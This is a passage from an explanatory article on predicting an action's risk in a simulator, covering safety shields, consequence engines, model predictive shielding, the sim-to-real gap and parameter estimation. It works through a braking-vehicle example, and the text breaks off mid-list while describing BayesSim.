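# Predicting the risk of an action in a simulator before taking it, and the gap between simulation and reality

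## What it means to predict an action's risk in simulation

A simulator is a computer program that imitates how some part of the world changes over time. Engineers use simulators when experiments on the real thing would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Pilots train in them, and many robots now practise walking or grasping in them before doing so in the real world. A simulator can also serve as a safety check when learning from real mistakes would do too much harm. An agent (a robot, a driverless car, or a program that acts on its own) first tries a proposed action in the simulator, then takes it in reality only if the simulated outcome is acceptable.

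How much trust a risk check in simulation deserves depends on what the simulator predicts and how far the prediction differs from what really happens. Most of the terms needed to describe either precisely come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results.

### States, actions, policies and simulators

The state, written s, is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a car approaching an obstacle, it includes the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. An action, a, is what the agent does in one time step, such as pressing the brake. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. The rule may be random, since wind or gravel can change where the car ends up even if it brakes in the same way. A policy, π, is a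 rule that chooses an action in each state. "Brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 10 m" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in speed and distance and outputs a pedal position.

A simulator replaces the real dynamics with a function:

s′ = f(s, a, θ, w)

Here s′ is the next state, w is any random numbers the program draws, and θ is the set of simulator parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as mass, friction or delay. Applying f repeatedly, with the policy choosing the actions, produces one simulated run, called a rollout. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, use a very simple simulator, a pendulum with θ = (mass of the bob, length of the rod). Their program also includes a value for gravity, but they hold it fixed.

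Real agents can rarely observe the state directly, so they must work it out from sensor readings. Even a perfect simulator will give a wrong prediction if it starts from the wrong state.

### A vehicle, an obstacle and a tenth of a second

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 10 m ahead. It must decide whether to brake now or hold its speed for 0.1 s first, perhaps to take one more camera image, which would show whether the obstacle is only a plastic bag.

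A vehicle that brakes fully from speed v stops after v²/(2μg) metres, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road. At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is about 5.1/μ metres. If an obstacle is 10 m ahead, braking at once avoids it only if μ is at least about 0.51. Holding speed for 0.1 s before braking leaves 9 m to stop in, which requires a μ of at least about 0.57. The decision therefore matters only when μ is between those two values, because the vehicle hits the obstacle either way on a slipperier road and stops in time either way on a grippier one.

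The state here is the speed and the distance to the obstacle, the action is to hold or brake, and θ is the single number μ. The constraint is that the distance must never reach zero.

### Risk, and why it depends on what comes next

The risk of an action is the probability that the agent breaks a constraint within some number of steps H, the horizon, given the action and the policy it follows afterwards:

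risk(s, a) = P(constraint broken within H steps | start in s, take a, then follow π)

The definition goes back to work such as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), which puts no limit on the horizon. Geibel and Wysotzki had in mind cases like a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They wanted to estimate the probability of an explosion separately and keep it below a set limit, because nobody would know that probability if the plant's controller just maximised yield minus a large penalty for explosions.

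The simulation horizon has to be long enough to include the harm. If the vehicle's simulator ran only half a second ahead, it would rate every action safe on every road, because even an unbraked vehicle needs one second to cover 10 m. Two seconds are enough because by then the vehicle has either stopped or hit the obstacle, whatever the value of μ.

The risk in the definition depends on the policy followed after the action. Suppose μ is 0.6. Holding speed for 0.1 s is safe if the vehicle then brakes. If it holds for another 0.1 s instead, only 8 m remain, stopping requires a μ of 0.64, and the vehicle crashes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of staying safe for h steps after an action as a sum over the possible next states. Each term multiplies the probability of reaching that state by the probability of staying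 safe for h − 1 steps from there, which depends on later actions.

That work assumes the best later actions available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) also considers the case where every later choice is the worst possible. For the vehicle, the best later choice is full braking and the worst is never braking. If it never brakes, every present action ends in a crash. An actual policy usually falls between the two.

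In the braking example, nothing is random once μ is fixed, so the risk is either 0 or 1. The risk falls between these values only because nobody knows μ exactly. If the designers know only that μ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, with all values equally likely, holding carries a risk of about 42 per cent and braking at once about 27 per cent. In other cases the dynamics are also random, for example because of gusts of wind, and a single risk figure combines this randomness with the uncertainty about μ. Measuring the road would reduce only the uncertainty about μ.

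### Expected cost and the worst case

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning limits something other than risk. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the set-up above (states, actions, dynamics) plus a reward for the agent to maximise; the constrained version adds a cost c for undesirable steps and a ceiling d on its expected total:

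maximise E[sum of rewards] subject to E[sum of costs] ≤ d

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this formulation among the most popular of the seven they compare in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They say it is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same tools work on both.

Expected cost and risk can come apart. Let each unsafe step cost 1. One policy has a 10 per cent chance of a single unsafe step in a run. Another has a 1 per cent chance of ten. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, yet their risks differ by a factor of ten. What does hold is an inequality, which Wachi and colleagues derive from the fact that the probability of at least one event never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities:

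risk ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

If the expected number of unsafe steps is below 0.01, the risk is therefore also below 1 per cent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a low risk does not guarantee a low expected number, so limiting that number may rule out policies whose risk was acceptable. The two quantities are equal if the first violation is counted once and ends the run. Geibel and Wysotzki use this method so that a standard learning algorithm can estimate the risk.

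In practice, people often use the cost version even when they care about risk. Mestres and colleagues extended their theory to cover probabilities directly, but found that training a humanoid robot and a drone on that constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal changes only when a whole run fails and so gives the learner little information. They trained on a smoothed cost per step instead. *Recovery RL* (2020) learns an estimate of future violations that discounts distant ones, so its output can understate the probability of a violation. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps gets a value of 0.12.

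Expected cost has the advantage that it can account for the severity of a collision, while risk counts all collisions alike. If the vehicle holds for 0.1 s, it reaches the obstacle at 1.7 m/s when μ is 0.55 and at 6.9 m/s when μ is 0.3. A cost based on impact speed differs between these two collisions. But expected cost also lets a rare terrible crash average out against many uneventful trips, so a ceiling on it is an odd choice as the only protection against catastrophe.

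A worst-case requirement must hold in every case considered, not just on average. One version requires the agent to keep the constraint with probability 1, despite any randomness in the dynamics. Another treats the dynamics themselves as uncertain and requires the constraint to hold for every candidate in some set. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the framework behind this second version, the robust Markov decision process, which scores a policy by its result under the least favourable dynamics in the set. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines risk with the worst case by computing the highest violation probability under any dynamics in the set. For the vehicle, if μ may lie anywhere from 0.52 to 0.8, a worst-case rule allows immediate braking and forbids holding. If the range extends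 down to 0.4, even immediate braking fails, and the vehicle has no permissible action.

### Checking an action and checking a policy

Designers can use a simulator to estimate the risk of a single action just before the agent takes it, by looking ahead from the current state. They can also estimate the risk of a whole policy before deployment, by running it many times from many starting points.

A run-time check uses the latest information to estimate the risk of a specific action. It can show, for example, that if the agent takes this action from its current state and then follows a given policy, the risk in the simulator is below 1 per cent. This does not bound the risk of the whole journey. An agent that makes a hundred such decisions, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of an accident, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident.

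A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. If the requirement is that a bad state is never reached, a purely local shield can guarantee it by blocking every action that could lead out of the safe states. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once some risk is allowed, no shield can both guarantee the limit on overall risk and leave every policy within that limit alone. The proof uses a case like the following. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room contains a fatal action and a harmless one, and the permitted overall risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. A shield in one room has no record of what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block an agent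 that was within the limit or let through one that was not. Assuming the worst about the agent's behaviour elsewhere restores the guarantee, but in the paper's experiments the resulting shields permitted the same actions as shields that allow no risk.

A check on a whole policy avoids the problem because it counts complete runs. It can support the claim that the policy breaks the constraint in at most 1 per cent of simulated runs when starting states are drawn from a given distribution. Because this figure is an average, the policy could still fail every time from one kind of start, provided such starts make up only 1 per cent of the total. If they are more common in deployment, the figure no longer applies. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a distribution gap, and it can arise even when the simulator's physics are right.

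### The sim-to-real gap

All of these statements are about the simulator, and they hold in the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what really happens from the same state and action.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy performs in simulation and in reality. For a safety check, the relevant measure of performance is risk, and a smaller reality gap does not guarantee a smaller performance gap. If a simulator sets μ to 0.9 on a road where it is 0.8, its stopping distance is wrong by 0.7 m, but it still correctly judges whether holding is safe. Setting μ to 0.58 where it is 0.55 is a smaller error, yet it leads the simulator to approve an action that ends in a collision.

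Part of the gap is parameter error, which better parameter values would remove. For example, a simulator set to μ = 0.7 for a dry road predicts that a vehicle will stop in 7.3 m, but the road is wet, μ is 0.5, and the vehicle needs 10.2 m. The formula is correct, but the value of μ is wrong. Rizvi and Tomar isolated this kind of error by using a second pendulum simulator in place of reality, with the same equations as the first but a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5 instead of 1.0 for both.

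The rest is structural error, which no parameter values would remove, because the simulator leaves something out or gets its form wrong. Suppose the real brakes take 0.1 s to engage, but in the simulator they act instantly. On a road where μ is 0.8, an engineer measures a stopping distance of 7.4 m from 10 m/s and sets μ to 0.69 in the simulator to match it. The simulator then predicts a stopping distance that is 0.25 m too short from 5 m/s and 2 m too long from 20 m/s. No single μ gives the right distance at every speed, because the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square.

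*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) uses an even simpler case, a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator computes work as effort times a constant, whose true value is 0.65, and ignores friction losses, which grow with effort. Fitting the constant to 11 noisy measurements gives 0.562 ± 0.029, and fitting it to 91 gives 0.571 ± 0.012. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty, so collecting more data makes the engineer more certain of a wrong value.

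Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the total error as roughly the sum of structural, parameter and numerical parts, where the numerical part comes from computing in finite steps. Changing the friction coefficient can't fix a time step that is too coarse, so numerical error counts as structural error here. Smyl also warns that data often cannot separate the parts. For example, the value of 0.69 partly reflects the brakes, even though it looks like a measurement of the road.

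One way to separate them is to repeat the fitting on simulated data that contains no structural error. *Vid2Sid* (2026) did this for a robotic finger and a robotic tentacle, replacing the real recordings with output from a simulator whose parameters were known, and recovered those parameters to within about 9 and 12 per cent on average. Because the fitting worked there, the authors attributed the remaining error in their real underwater tests to the simulator's structure.

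Rewriting the simulator moves the boundary between the two kinds of error. For example, adding a brake delay to θ turns a structural error into a parameter error, which can be measured. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) lists actuator delay, tyre stiffness and friction among the quantities that engineers estimate for racing cars. It adds that a car's dynamics change with speed, temperature and road surface, so fitting a value once is not enough.

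## Checking an action by looking ahead

A run-time check goes through the same loop every time the agent has to choose an action:

1. Copy the present state into the simulator.
2. Apply the proposed action.
3. Continue the rollout to the end of the horizon, with an assumed policy for the agent and assumed behaviour for everything around it.
4. Score the outcome against the constraint.
5. Execute the action in reality if the outcome is acceptable. If it isn't, replace the action with another one or refuse to act.

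In the braking example with μ at 0.6, the program copies the vehicle's speed and distance into the simulator, holds the simulated vehicle's speed for 0.1 s and then brakes fully. The simulated vehicle stops in time, so the program lets the real one hold its speed. A tenth of a second later, the program repeats the check with new measurements. This time the simulated vehicle crashes, so the program makes the real one brake instead.

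Look-ahead methods differ mainly in what the simulated agent does after the proposed action. In some, it continues that action, and in others it switches to a simple emergency policy such as braking. The procedure is the same when the simulator is learned, as it is for some agents built on language models.

### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and colleagues built this loop into small robots and named it a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, simulates each available action, rates the consequences and passes the ratings to the part of the controller that chooses what to do.

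*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an early experiment in which a robot heads for a target past a hole in the ground while a second robot, standing in for a human, moves towards the hole. In the scoring scheme the paper outlines, each robot gets 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If every action leaves the human equally safe, the first robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least bad for the human, even if that means getting in the human's way and risking a collision. The robots in the experiment used a weighted sum of scores to the same effect.

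With one "human" present, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. The result depended on noise, which of the two moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Better prediction would not have helped in runs where the robot was too far away.

### A robot crossing a busy corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested using the consequence engine to keep a robot clear of moving obstacles. The robot had to travel 2 m along a corridor 1 m wide, at no more than 0.1 m/s, while five identical robots wandered there. It was supposed to keep at least 0.22 m away from the other robots.

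About twice a second, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of all six robots. The engine then simulated the robot heading for each of several points on a grid, while the other five moved and avoided one another as they would under their real controllers. Points nearer the goal had higher base values. If another robot came within 0.22 m during a simulation, the engine subtracted a penalty about a hundred times the largest base value. The robot set off for the point with the highest total and could switch to a different one half a second later.

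For comparison, Blum and colleagues ran the same journey with a reactive controller that drove straight at the goal and turned away only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Both controllers faced the same starting positions. The team repeated the comparison 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, where the simulated robot carried its own inner simulator.

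| Average per run | Reactive, real | Look-ahead, real | Reactive, simulated | Look-ahead, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 0.22 m | 25.2% | 2.05% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Rollouts per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

Looking ahead cut the real robot's time in danger by more than 90 per cent, but the robot travelled 37 per cent further and took 61 per cent longer. Danger was measured by closeness, not by collisions, which the reactive robot's infrared sensors were there to prevent. Those sensors could not detect anything 0.22 m away, so the reactive robot could not keep the distance it was judged on. A reactive controller with access to the motion-capture data would have been harder to beat.

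In the simulated runs, the inner simulator matched the "reality" outside it because both were the same program. On real robots, the look-ahead robot's time in danger rose about sixfold, while the reactive robot's barely changed. The increase occurred even though the position measurements were almost free of noise and the inner simulator ran the other robots' actual control code, which would be unavailable if the robot had to predict pedestrians instead.

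### When both robots look ahead

The other robots in the corridor had no simulators. Blum and colleagues warned that two robots with consequence engines might get in each other's way, because each engine predicts, roughly, that the other robot will keep moving as it is. Both would swerve, predict a new collision, and swerve back.

Winfield described a test of this in *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018). Two simulated robots approached each other like people on a pavement. They usually passed without trouble, but in between 10% and 20% of trials they kept sidestepping into each other's way. In one trial each robot turned five times before they got past. The deadlock resolved itself, though Winfield did not yet know why. Blum and colleagues had suggested that noise would break the symmetry.

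The dance results from a structural error in the inner simulator, which does not model how the other robot's next move depends on this robot's action. More accurate friction or motor values would not fix this. The same error could affect any look-ahead check among people or machines that react to the agent.

### Model predictive shielding

The consequence engine also cannot guarantee safety after the rollout ends. An action can look safe throughout a ten-second rollout but leave the robot boxed in a second later. Model predictive shielding addresses this by requiring that the robot still have a way to reach safety after the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced the method for robots with known, deterministic dynamics.

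The method has these ingredients:

- A learned policy, which does the task well but may be unsafe. It can be any neural network.
- A backup policy, which is there only to keep the robot safe.
- A set of invariant states. These are safe states from which the backup policy keeps the robot within the set for ever. For the vehicle, they are the states in which it is stationary and clear of the obstacle.

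A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting from there, brings the robot to an invariant state in fewer than N steps without breaking the constraint on the way. Writing f(x, a) for the state that follows x after action a, the rule is:

shield(x) = the learned action, if f(x, learned action) is recoverable; otherwise, the backup action

To apply the rule, the program simulates one step of the learned policy and then simulates the backup policy from the resulting state. In the braking example, holding speed leads to a recoverable state from 10 m but not from 9 m. The robot can return to its learned policy as soon as the check passes again, so an intervention does not have to end in a full stop.

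For most robots, Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. One part keeps the robot at rest near a balance point, such as standing upright or hovering, and must be proven to work there. The other part is meant to bring the moving robot to such a point. It needs no proof and can be a neural network, because the shield tests it in simulation at every step. If it often fails, fewer states are recoverable and the shield intervenes more often, but the robot is no less safe.

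Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy was trained on 200-step runs and stayed safe throughout runs of that length. Over 1,000 steps it moved the cart well, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every state was safe at both lengths, although in the 200-step runs the cart covered less ground than it did without the shield. A version without the recovery part was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

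### Why it works, and which step fails

The proof is by induction. Suppose the simulator is exact and the robot starts in an invariant state, which is recoverable by definition. It is enough to show that if the state at step t is recoverable, so is the state at step t + 1. Since every recoverable state is safe, this implies that the robot stays safe forever.

If the learned action passes the check, the shield executes it, and the system enters the state that the program has just found to be recoverable.

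If the learned action fails the check, the shield executes the backup action. The current state is recoverable, so the backup policy has a safe path from there to the invariant set. The backup action moves the robot one step along that path, and the rest of the path is still safe and ends in the invariant set, so the next state is recoverable too. If the robot is already in the invariant set, the backup action keeps it there.

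This argument doesn't depend on the learned policy, but it assumes that the simulator correctly predicts the next state and the backup path. If the simulator is wrong, the check proves only that the simulated next state is recoverable in the simulator, whereas the induction requires the real next state to be recoverable in reality.

Suppose the simulator uses μ = 0.6, but the road's true value is 0.55. The shield lets the vehicle hold its speed for 0.1 s, after which the real vehicle needs 9.3 m to stop but has only 9 m. From then on the shield orders full braking, the best available action, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle. Repeating the check with fresh measurements doesn't help, because the simulator keeps predicting a successful stop until about 2.9 m remain, long after braking could have prevented the collision.

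An inexact simulator can also make a set seem invariant when it is not. Bastani computed the invariant set for the cart from a polynomial approximation of its dynamics, and acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold in such cases, though no violations occurred in the experiment.

### Random disturbances

When wind or sensor noise disturbs the robot, a single rollout of the backup policy is no longer enough to determine whether a state is recoverable. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, use many rollouts instead. They assume that the dynamics are known except for a random disturbance at each step, which is drawn from a known distribution.

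The program simulates the backup policy repeatedly with different random pushes. For each time step, it finds the smallest box that contains all the simulated states at that step. The boxes form a tube around the planned path. The shield accepts the learned action only if the whole tube lies within the safe states and its end lies within the invariant set. With enough simulations, the real path will stay inside the tube with high probability. The number of simulations needed rises steeply as the permitted risk falls.

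In tests on a cart-pole and two kinds of simulated vehicle among obstacles, the robust shield had a safety probability of 1. Bastani's original shield, which ignores the disturbances, was only slightly safer than no shield, even though the disturbances changed the velocities by at most 0.01 per step. The robust shield reduced performance most for the vehicle that steered like a car, whose chance of reaching its goal fell by about 20 per cent.

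The theorem is weaker than these results. It guarantees only that if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one probably is too. Li and Bastani explain that it can't cover an endless run, because a random push of unlimited size will eventually be large enough to knock the robot out of the safe states. Recalculating the boxes at each step took too long, so they calculated them once from a fixed starting state and reused them everywhere, which breaks even the one-step guarantee.

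### A better way to recover

A backup policy that can only stop an agent may keep it safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If a robot's path runs past an obstacle, the robot may approach, trigger the shield, halt and try again indefinitely. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) keep Bastani's check but change what happens when it rejects an action. A planner searches for the sequence of five actions with the highest total reward, including a learned estimate of the reward that would follow. The original backup policy must be able to recover from every state on the plan. The robot takes the plan's first action, or uses the backup policy if the planner finds no plan.

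Safety still follows from the induction, because the robot only moves between recoverable states, but performance improves. On eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the new method triggered the shield 76 per cent less often than Bastani's. In the hardest task, the robot had to reach a goal behind two thick rotating walls with small gaps, and Bastani's method often left it stuck outside the first wall. The learned policy also improved by imitating the planner's detours, which would be impossible if the robot always halted instead.

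Like the original, this variant needs an exact model without randomness. It relies on that model more heavily because its detours take the robot closer to obstacles than stopping would.

### Learning the dynamics while shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns the agent's dynamics instead of assuming the agent knows them. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state from past observations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is greatest where there are few observations.

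The program starts with a bell-shaped distribution around the measured state. It uses formulas instead of random samples to calculate how that distribution moves and spreads over N steps under the backup policy. At each step it computes an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − εₜ, where εₜ is the risk allowed at that decision. The program allows the learned action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

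The theory defines a state as ε-recoverable if one learned action followed by backup actions will reach the invariant set safely with probability at least 1 − ε. The main theorem then adds up the risks. If the agent starts in a true invariant set, and the shield allows a learned action at step t only from an εₜ-recoverable state, then

P(every state up to step T is safe) ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T)

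An allowance of 1 in 10,000 per step therefore guarantees a safety probability of about 0.98 over 200 steps, but only 0.90 over 1,000.

A second theorem gives three conditions under which the ellipsoids are reliable. The dynamics must not change too abruptly between neighbouring states. The true distribution of future states must be close to bell-shaped. The Gaussian process must also be well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty. This last condition holds with probability 1 − δ, so the guarantee does too.

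The third condition is the most doubtful. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it by sampling from the fitted model, and on one obstacle-avoidance task the samples failed the test at every step from the 12th to the 20th. They consider the departures from a bell curve mostly negligible across their tasks. But a bell curve that fits well in the middle can still be wrong in the tails, which matter when the allowance is 1 in 10,000.

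After training, the shielded agents broke no constraints on ten simulated tasks. On seven, they earned the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods, or tied for it. PPO-Lagrangian, a common training method that limits expected cost, ended with a safety probability of zero on four tasks. The shielded agents broke constraints early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to be well calibrated. An agent that must not have any accidents would need to get that data elsewhere.

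The method also takes the backup policy and invariant set as given. In these experiments, the researchers computed them from the tasks' own equations or simulator, although the agent itself did not know the dynamics. For a real robot, somebody would have to establish an invariant set without the true equations, which is a large part of the original problem.

### How far ahead, and how fast

A longer horizon lets the consequence engine detect more dangers, up to a point. Blum and colleagues wanted about 10 s, long enough for the robot to travel 1 m and get out of the way. Far beyond that, prediction errors grow and some simulated robot eventually comes too close, whatever the action. With an unlimited horizon, every action would look dangerous and the robot would never move. They used rollouts of 7.5 to 15 s, lengthening them by half after a safe result and shortening them by a fifth after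 a dangerous one. A shortened rollout can miss a distant danger that the longer one detected.

In model predictive shielding, a shorter horizon makes the check stricter. A rollout passes only if it reaches the invariant set within the horizon, and the proof covers whatever happens after that. With μ at 0.6, the vehicle takes 1.7 s to stop from 10 m/s. With a one-second horizon, the shield would have to keep the vehicle below about 5.9 m/s. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the choice of N affects the computing time and how often the shield intervenes, but not their safety proof.

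Computing time limits all of these methods. Blum and colleagues' simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, so it could complete 30 rollouts of 10 s in half a second. Even so, they had to ignore destinations and robots outside an area around their own robot. Bastani's shield needs only one rollout of the backup policy per decision, and if time runs out, the program can safely treat the action as having failed the check. The more elaborate versions are slower. Banerjee and colleagues' planner took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code, during which the vehicle in the braking example would travel 4 m. On the cart-pole, Goodall and Belardinelli's check took 1.7 s for a horizon of 20 steps and 6.5 s for 100, by which time a real pole would have fallen. All the proofs assume that decisions are instantaneous, so a robot that moves during the computation needs to start the rollout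 from where it will be when the computation finishes.

### When no safe action is left

Blum and colleagues' robot penalises dangerous actions but does not rule them out. If every action is dangerous, they all carry the same penalty, and the robot picks whichever one makes the most progress towards its goal. That is a poor rule for an emergency. Dennis and colleagues describe a better one, which ranks bad outcomes by severity and chooses the least harmful. They rebuilt the hole experiment on a small grid and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run, to see what they could prove. They could not prove that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach.

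A model predictive shield that starts in a recoverable state never runs out of safe actions if its simulator is exact. If the simulator is inexact, the shield can run out, and it then follows the backup policy whether or not that policy is safe. For example, if the road is too slippery for the vehicle to stop within 10 m, a backup policy that only brakes will hit the obstacle, even if there is room to steer around it. Banerjee and colleagues' planner would probably also fail to find the swerve, because it considers only states from which braking still works.

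Even when a backup policy exists, it may be too weak to be useful. Goodall and Belardinelli tried their shield on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. They could verify only a tiny invariant set around its balance point, so almost no other state counted as recoverable. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the robot stood in place without ever falling.

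Sometimes designers have no backup policy and cannot write down which states are unsafe. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, instead check whether the agent can undo an action. They assume that an agent cannot escape an unsafe state, as when a robot has fallen into a sinkhole, so any state it can get back from must be safe. Their program simulates the proposed action and then searches for a sequence of actions that returns the agent to within a set distance of where it was. If it finds none, it gets a different action from the learned policy, and after a fixed number of failures it ends the run and resets the environment.

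A cart-pole agent trained in this way broke the constraint in none of its training episodes, compared with 77 per cent for an unshielded agent. Its final reward was almost the same. In a test with 300,000 short random runs among obstacles, the check never accepted an unsafe action, but it rejected safe ones about 264,000 times under a strict definition of "back where it was" and about 28,000 times under a looser one. It would also reject any harmless action that is permanent, such as putting down a parcel that the robot cannot pick up again.

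Pflueger and Everett's planner searched with the same dynamics that governed the agent, so the experiments did not test it against a sim-to-real gap. The planner can also abandon the run as a last resort, but only in training. A vehicle on a real road cannot reset the environment, and for some agents, such as an aircraft in flight, even stopping is unsafe.

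## Estimating the simulator's parameters from real data

Engineers reduce parameter error, such as a friction coefficient set too high, by adjusting the simulator's parameters until its output matches recordings of the real system. This process is called system identification.

### Fitting by least squares

Engineers first run the real system and record its states and actions. They then replay the same actions in the simulator and choose the parameters that make the total squared prediction error as small as possible:

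θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ, θ)‖²

Here sₜ and aₜ are the recorded state and action at step t, and f is the simulator without its random numbers. This version restarts the simulator from the recorded state at every step. Engineers can also start it once and replay the whole sequence, which is closer to a look-ahead check because small errors add up from step to step.

Suppose the designers of the braking vehicle make four test stops from 5 m/s and measure stopping distances of 1.60, 2.24, 1.80 and 2.20 m. For each stop the simulator predicts v²/(2μg), or about 1.27/μ metres. The squared error is smallest when this prediction equals the average measurement, 1.96 m, which gives μ = 0.65.

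Most simulators are too complicated to solve for their parameters by hand, so engineers search for values that fit the real data. An evolution strategy runs the simulator with a batch of candidate settings, keeps those that fit best and draws the next batch around them. A differentiable simulator also calculates how its output changes with each parameter, so engineers can tell how to adjust the parameters to improve the fit. Heiden, Macklin and colleagues (2022) built one for robotic cutting, *DiSECt*, and used it to estimate hundreds of parameters of the material being cut.

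Least squares gives one value per parameter, with no indication of how far off it might be. The designers would also have got 0.65 from 400 stops with the same average, but with far more reason to trust it. Holding speed for 0.1 s is acceptable in the simulator when μ is 0.65, but that result is unreliable if there is a fair chance that the real μ is below the required 0.57.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, give two reasons why training a robot in a single best-fit simulator can make it behave unsafely in reality. Real data are scarce, so the best fit partly reflects noise, and the simulator still has structural errors even at the best parameter setting.

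### From one value to a distribution

Bayesian estimation gives a probability to every parameter value instead of picking one. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which expresses what the engineers believe before the tests, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", and that constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of getting the recorded data if the parameters were θ.

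In the braking example, suppose the prior for μ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, and each measured distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The average of four measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.15 m. Near μ = 0.65, an error of 0.15 m in the distance corresponds to an error of 0.05 in μ, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05. Most of it lies between 0.55 and 0.75, and the risk of holding depends on the small part below 0.57. With 400 stops, the posterior's standard deviation would shrink to 0.005.

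This was easy because the designers had a formula for the stopping distance and another for the measurement error. A simulator of gravel or snow has no such formula. It takes in parameters and random numbers and produces a trajectory. The designers can run it forwards, but to find the probability of a particular trajectory they would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of random numbers that leads to it. If the program is commercial, they may not even have its equations. Methods that estimate a posterior using only forward runs are called likelihood-free or simulation-based inference.

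### Approximate Bayesian computation

The oldest of these methods counts how often simulated data come close to the real data instead of calculating the likelihood. The program draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the value if the simulated data fall within a distance ε of the real data. After many repetitions, the kept values form an approximate sample from the posterior, because values that are more likely to produce data close to the real data are kept more often.

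For the vehicle, the program would draw a μ between 0.4 and 0.8, simulate four stops with random measurement errors, and keep μ if the simulated average came within 0.02 m of 1.96 m. It would keep about 3 per cent of draws. A smaller tolerance ε gives a better approximation but rejects more draws, and the number rejected for each one kept grows quickly with the number of measurements to match. If ten unrelated averages each had to match this closely, the program would keep fewer than one draw in a hundred trillion.

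### BayesSim

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, introduced a method to robotics that learns from every simulation instead of throwing most of them away. It works as follows:

1. Draw many parameter settings from the prior. For a cart balancing a pole, the paper used 1,000.
2. Run the simulator with each setting, always with the same policy.
3. Reduce each trajectory to a short list of summary statistics, such as the average change in each state variable and how closely those changes follow the actions.
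4. Train a model, q(θ | x), that takes in a summary x and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters. The distribution is a weighted sum of bell curves, so it can have several peaks. Training maximises the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs.
5. Run the same policy on the real robot, summarise the trajectory in the same way, and feed the summary to the trained model. Its output is the estimated posterior.

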